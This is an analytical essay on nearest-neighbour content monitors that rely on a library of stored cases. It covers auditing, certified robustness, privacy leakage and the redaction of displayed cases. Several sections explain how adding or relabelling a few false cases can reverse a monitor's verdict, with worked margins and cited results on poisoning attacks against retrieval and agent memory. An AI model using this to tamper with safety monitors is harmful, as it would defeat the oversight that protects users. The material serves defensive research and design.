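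*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also see incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs. For a monitor with a case library, those logs should include appeals and every change to a stored label. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. User reports of harmful messages are worth collecting because they can reveal ones the monitor missed that would take weeks to find by random sampling.

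Operators have good reason to limit access to a case library because it contains other people's messages. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that technical evaluators work on sensitive material in clean rooms, with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which auditors develop tests on mock data and submit them to run on the real system. An auditor could write a label-swap test using an invented library, have it run on the real one, and receive only the share of verdicts that changed.

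This keeps the messages private, but the auditor has to trust the operator to run the test on the real library. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for that trust. With *ExpProof* (2025), for example, an operator commits to one model and one explanation method, then proves, without revealing the model, that each explanation came from that model and method. A similar proof for the label-swap test would not show whether the labels are correct, so someone would still have to read a sample of the cases in the clean room.

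## What do stored cases expose to attack and leakage?

An operator can change verdicts within seconds by correcting a mislabelled case, without retraining. Anyone else who manages to add or relabel a case can do the same. Displaying the cases also exposes other people's messages to readers.

### How many false cases reverse a vote?

In a plain vote, the number depends on the margin. Suppose $s_a$ of the $k$ voting cases support the verdict and $s_b$ oppose it. A false case that lands among the $k$ nearest adds one opposing vote and pushes out the farthest voter. In the worst case that voter supported the verdict, so the margin shrinks by two. With an odd $k$ there are no ties, and $e$ false cases reverse the verdict when

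$$s_b + e > s_a - e, \quad\text{that is,}\quad e > \frac{s_a - s_b}{2}$$

Two false cases are enough to reverse the four-to-one vote to flag the lock question. The first replaces the question about burglars in the vote, making it three to two. The second replaces another flagged question, and the monitor then allows the lock question. Relabelling two of the flagged cases would also reverse the vote.

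The reading times below assume 20 words per case and 240 words a minute.

| Voting cases | Split | False cases that can reverse it | Time to read every voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 1 | 25 seconds |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 2 | 25 seconds |
| 51 | 26 to 25 | 1 | Over 4 minutes |
| 51 | 45 to 6 | 20 | Over 4 minutes |

A larger *k* therefore resists tampering only where the neighbours mostly agree, and few reviewers would read 51 cases. A larger *k* also needs a large library. kNNGuard stores only 100 prompts, so 51 neighbours would be just over half of the library, whether or not they resembled the input.

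The same number measures how easily a user can contest the verdict. With a four-to-one vote, two labels have to change to reverse the verdict, whether a user gets them corrected or a saboteur gets them falsified. Changing *k* makes correction and sabotage both harder or both easier.

Weighted votes are easier to manipulate. In the weighted vote on the lock question, a single false "allowed" case within a distance of 0.33 would reverse the verdict, and one nearly identical to the question could outweigh any number of others. The operator can limit this by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, reversing the verdict would take two false cases, but the cap would also halve the weight of the locked-out tenant's question, the user's best precedent.

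### What a guarantee covers

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turns the margin rule into a guarantee called certified accuracy, the lowest accuracy a classifier can have on a test set after someone adds, removes or alters up to $e$ training examples. Suppose a monitor judges 900 of 1,000 test items correctly, and 700 of those verdicts have a margin above 20. Then up to ten changes to the library cannot push its accuracy below 70%.

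They tested the idea on handwritten digits and small photographs, with *k* set to 5,000. Nearest-neighbour methods beat two earlier defences, bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation, which take a vote among many models, each trained on part of the data. One false example can corrupt several of those models but only one neighbour's vote. With 1,000 false examples among the digits, a version in which every case within a fixed distance votes had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's.

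The guarantee lowers accuracy when nobody has tampered with the data. A smaller *k* was more accurate on clean data, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the number of false examples grew. The guarantee harms the explanation more, since reading 5,000 short posts would take about seven hours.

The guarantee also requires a sound embedding model and does not cover a sender who rewords a message to get different neighbours. The guarantee would not hold for kNNGuard as it stands, because kNNGuard weights its votes and uses the stored prompts to rescale distances, so one false prompt can affect more than one vote.

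*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that needs far fewer cases, classifying images with only a handful of stored examples per label. For each label, the method measures the distance from the image to every example, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then combines this average with the image's similarity to a written description of the label. On one image collection, it had a certified accuracy of 92% with three corrupted examples, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. On another, with no corrupted examples, it classified 98% of images correctly, compared with 80% for a nearest-neighbour vote.

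In a monitor, the written policy could serve as the description. But dropping the smallest distance on the "allowed" side of the lock question would discard the tenant's case. Like a cap on weights, this defence limits the influence of a single very close case, and a flagged user may have only one such case to rely on.

### Can a retrieved-case judge have a margin?

A language model that reads all its cases in one prompt doesn't decide by counting their votes, and even harmless text in the prompt can change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language-model monitors on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without added Wikipedia passages. On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten. The passages carried no labels, so the experiment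 does not show how much effect a false precedent would have.

One remedy is to split the retrieved passages into groups. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer a question from each group separately, then combine the answers. With clean passages, this method answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, its answer was also guaranteed to stay correct whatever a small number of corrupted passages contained, a guarantee ordinary retrieval lacks.

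A monitor could give its judge each of five cases in a separate prompt, then take a vote among the five verdicts. The margin rule would apply again, provided the judge always gives the same verdict for the same prompt. But the monitor would have to run the judge five times, and no prompt would contain both the tenant's question and a burglary question. Mishra and colleagues found that the language model was most useful when the cases disagreed, so this defence removes much of the reason for using one as the judge.

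*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares many small subsets of the retrieved texts and selects one that lies close to most of the others. This requires more than half of the subsets to be free of false texts. If ten texts are compared in pairs, the method tolerates two false texts, which leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but not three, which leave only 21. With 20% of the texts corrupted, its accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. However, the language model receives a weighted average of the selected texts' embeddings, which people cannot read, so the operator could display only the texts behind the average.

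### Controlling who changes the library

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that no fixed filter that checks only an entry's content is guaranteed to keep out false entries, because someone can always write a false entry that reads like a true one. The operator therefore has to control who can add entries. In Sharma's design for AI agents' memories, the server cryptographically signs every entry that arrives by an authorised route and ignores unsigned ones. This cut the success rate of attacks that add unsigned entries from at least 93% to zero.

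Signatures don't stop an authorised contributor from adding something false. As a second defence, the model answers five times, each time using five entries drawn at random from the 20 nearest, and the majority answer is used. A single false entry appears in a quarter of the draws on average, so it has a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five. In tests, the false answer won 8.0% of the time. With two false entries, the same calculation gives a limit of about 40%, so entries still need to be checked before they are added. Performance on ordinary questions was 90% with signatures alone and 85% with both defences. The random draws also complicate the explanation, because the decision record has to list the cases behind each of the five answers.

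The first safeguard for a case library is to let only a few named people add or relabel cases. A second reviewer should approve each change, and should label the case before seeing the first reviewer's label. If each reviewer misses one false case in 20 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case one time in 400. Their errors may not be independent, though, because a well-written false case may well fool both. Signed versions of the library record who changed what and let the operator restore an earlier version.

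The operator should also limit how much any one source can contribute. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) does this for web search by sampling documents according to how reliable they are. A simpler rule would allow each source one vote per verdict. One account could then still reverse a three-to-two vote, but not a four-to-one vote, which takes two cases. The rule should cover appeals too, since a successful appeal can add a case.

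An entry added by mistake spreads errors in the same way as one added as sabotage. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images for automatic removal. Meta's systems then removed the cartoon across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The Board called for limits on how long a wrong entry can stay there. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeal results to find such errors. In a case library, once a case has contributed to two overturned verdicts, an operator could suspend it from voting until two people have reviewed it.

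### What the cases reveal about people

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied explanations that return the most influential training records. They trained small classifiers and checked how often a training record appeared in the explanation of its own prediction. When a record appears there, anyone who already has it learns for certain that it was in the training data.

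| Training data | One record shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital records | 33% | 63% | 75% |

Unusual records were often more exposed. With five records shown, the exposure rate was 84% for the few photographs that contained birds and 100% for hospital patients under ten, although each training set had only about four such patients. But in the census data, the rate for Black people was 16%, below the average of 21%. By combining many explanations, the researchers recovered 99.4% of the photographs, but only 4.6% of the census records and 4.0% of the hospital records. They conclude that example-based explanations are useful but not safe.

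A display of nearest neighbours leaks more than these figures suggest. A message identical to a stored case is at distance 0 from it, so the stored case comes first in the list. Someone who already has the text of a case could therefore confirm that it is in the library, and this would work for nearly every case. A message that matches only part of a stored case may bring up the rest, including a name or address that the person typing did not know.

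*DeepLeak* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations also pose privacy risks, so replacing real cases with altered versions of the user's own message does not remove the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes a way to identify training records from their influence on their own predictions. This requires access to the model and its training data, so it is mainly a threat from insiders.

*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) proposes differential privacy as a defence. This method adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. It can't protect a record that the monitor displays. It also conflicts with contestability, because a flagged user is looking for a single case that strongly influenced the decision.

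### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the system is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something similar. Dodge thinks some of the following objections may apply even then.

People dislike example-based explanations, but their preferences are a poor guide to what helps them catch errors. Dodge cites a more troubling result from van der Waa and colleagues, in which examples led people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues later found a similar effect with bird pictures.

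Dodge's second objection is that the same distance can mean different things. A small difference can reverse the verdict near the boundary between two labels but changes nothing far from it. Missing information makes this worse, as in the lock question, where the message does not say whose flat it is. The objection is sound, but in a monitor that decides by a vote of the nearest cases, the distances also determine the verdict. The display therefore reveals a fault in the monitor, and removing the display would hide that fault without fixing it.

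The third objection is that a few examples are too little evidence for a large claim. In an earlier study by Dodge and colleagues, 16% of the explanations contradicted the system's prediction, because fewer than half of the people with identical records had the predicted outcome. Dodge is right that five cases cannot show that a monitor is fit for use. But a flagged user claims only that one verdict rests on a wrong label, and a single case can establish that. An explanation that contradicts the system's prediction can also help a reviewer notice that the verdict may be wrong.

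Finally, Dodge objects that example-based explanations require the system to still have its training data and be free to show it. A monitor with a case library meets the first condition. The second is the hardest to answer, because a combination of details can identify someone even without a name.

As alternatives to cases, Dodge likes visual explanations, such as charts and search trees, and names three kinds of written explanation that appear better. One kind lists the changes that would have altered the decision. It contains nobody else's words, but it gives the user no past decision to dispute, and for the lock question it would show a burglar what to type to get a different decision.

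### Showing cases without exposing them

An operator may have three reasons to withhold a case: it contains someone else's words, it is harmful to read, or it shows what the monitor lets through. The last reason applies most to allowed cases close to the boundary, which are also the most useful in an appeal. For questions about locks, seeing an allowed case would help an attacker little, because anyone can think of claiming to live somewhere. The operator has a much better reason to show allowed cases only to auditors when the questions are about explosives.

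| What the user sees | Is the display still faithful? | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Yes, if the case affected the verdict | Everything |
| Redacted text | Only if the removed words did not matter to the distance or the label | Details that identify someone in combination |
| Paraphrase | Only if it gives the same verdict in place of the original | The meaning, and sometimes the person |
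| Synthetic case | Yes if it voted; otherwise it only illustrates the rule | What the monitor allows |
| Label and reason, with the text for auditors only | Auditors can check, but the user cannot | Whatever the reason reveals |

The simplest way to keep an edited case faithful is to edit it before it enters the library, so that the user sees the same version the monitor used. Editing changes the embeddings, so the operator has to measure the monitor's errors again. If only auditors can see the cases, the monitor can keep using the originals, but the user has to rely on someone else to find grounds for contesting the decision. A reference number for each case would at least let the user ask a reviewer to check its label.

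Editing also changes how people judge a case. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, and one saw them with offensive phrases paraphrased. A fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

| Version | Average severity rating of hateful comments | Accuracy | Share of hateful comments caught |
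|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Targets hidden | 3.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased | 3.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

All three edited versions seemed significantly less severe than the originals. A user who sees softened cases may therefore conclude that the monitor flags mild messages, and dispute correct labels. With 20 people in each group, the differences in the share of hateful comments caught could be due to chance.

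Park and colleagues designed the edits to protect moderators, who can suffer lasting harm from reading abuse. Displaying stored cases adds to that exposure: a reviewer who handles 200 flags a day, each with four flagged cases, has 800 more harmful texts to read. In the experiment, 75% of the people who saw paraphrases agreed that paraphrasing protected their well-being, but every group felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between groups. The experiment covered only one session, not months of such work. Until someone has measured the longer-term effects, an operator can reduce the exposure more reliably by showing fewer cases, with the label and reason first and the full text only when the reviewer needs to check them.
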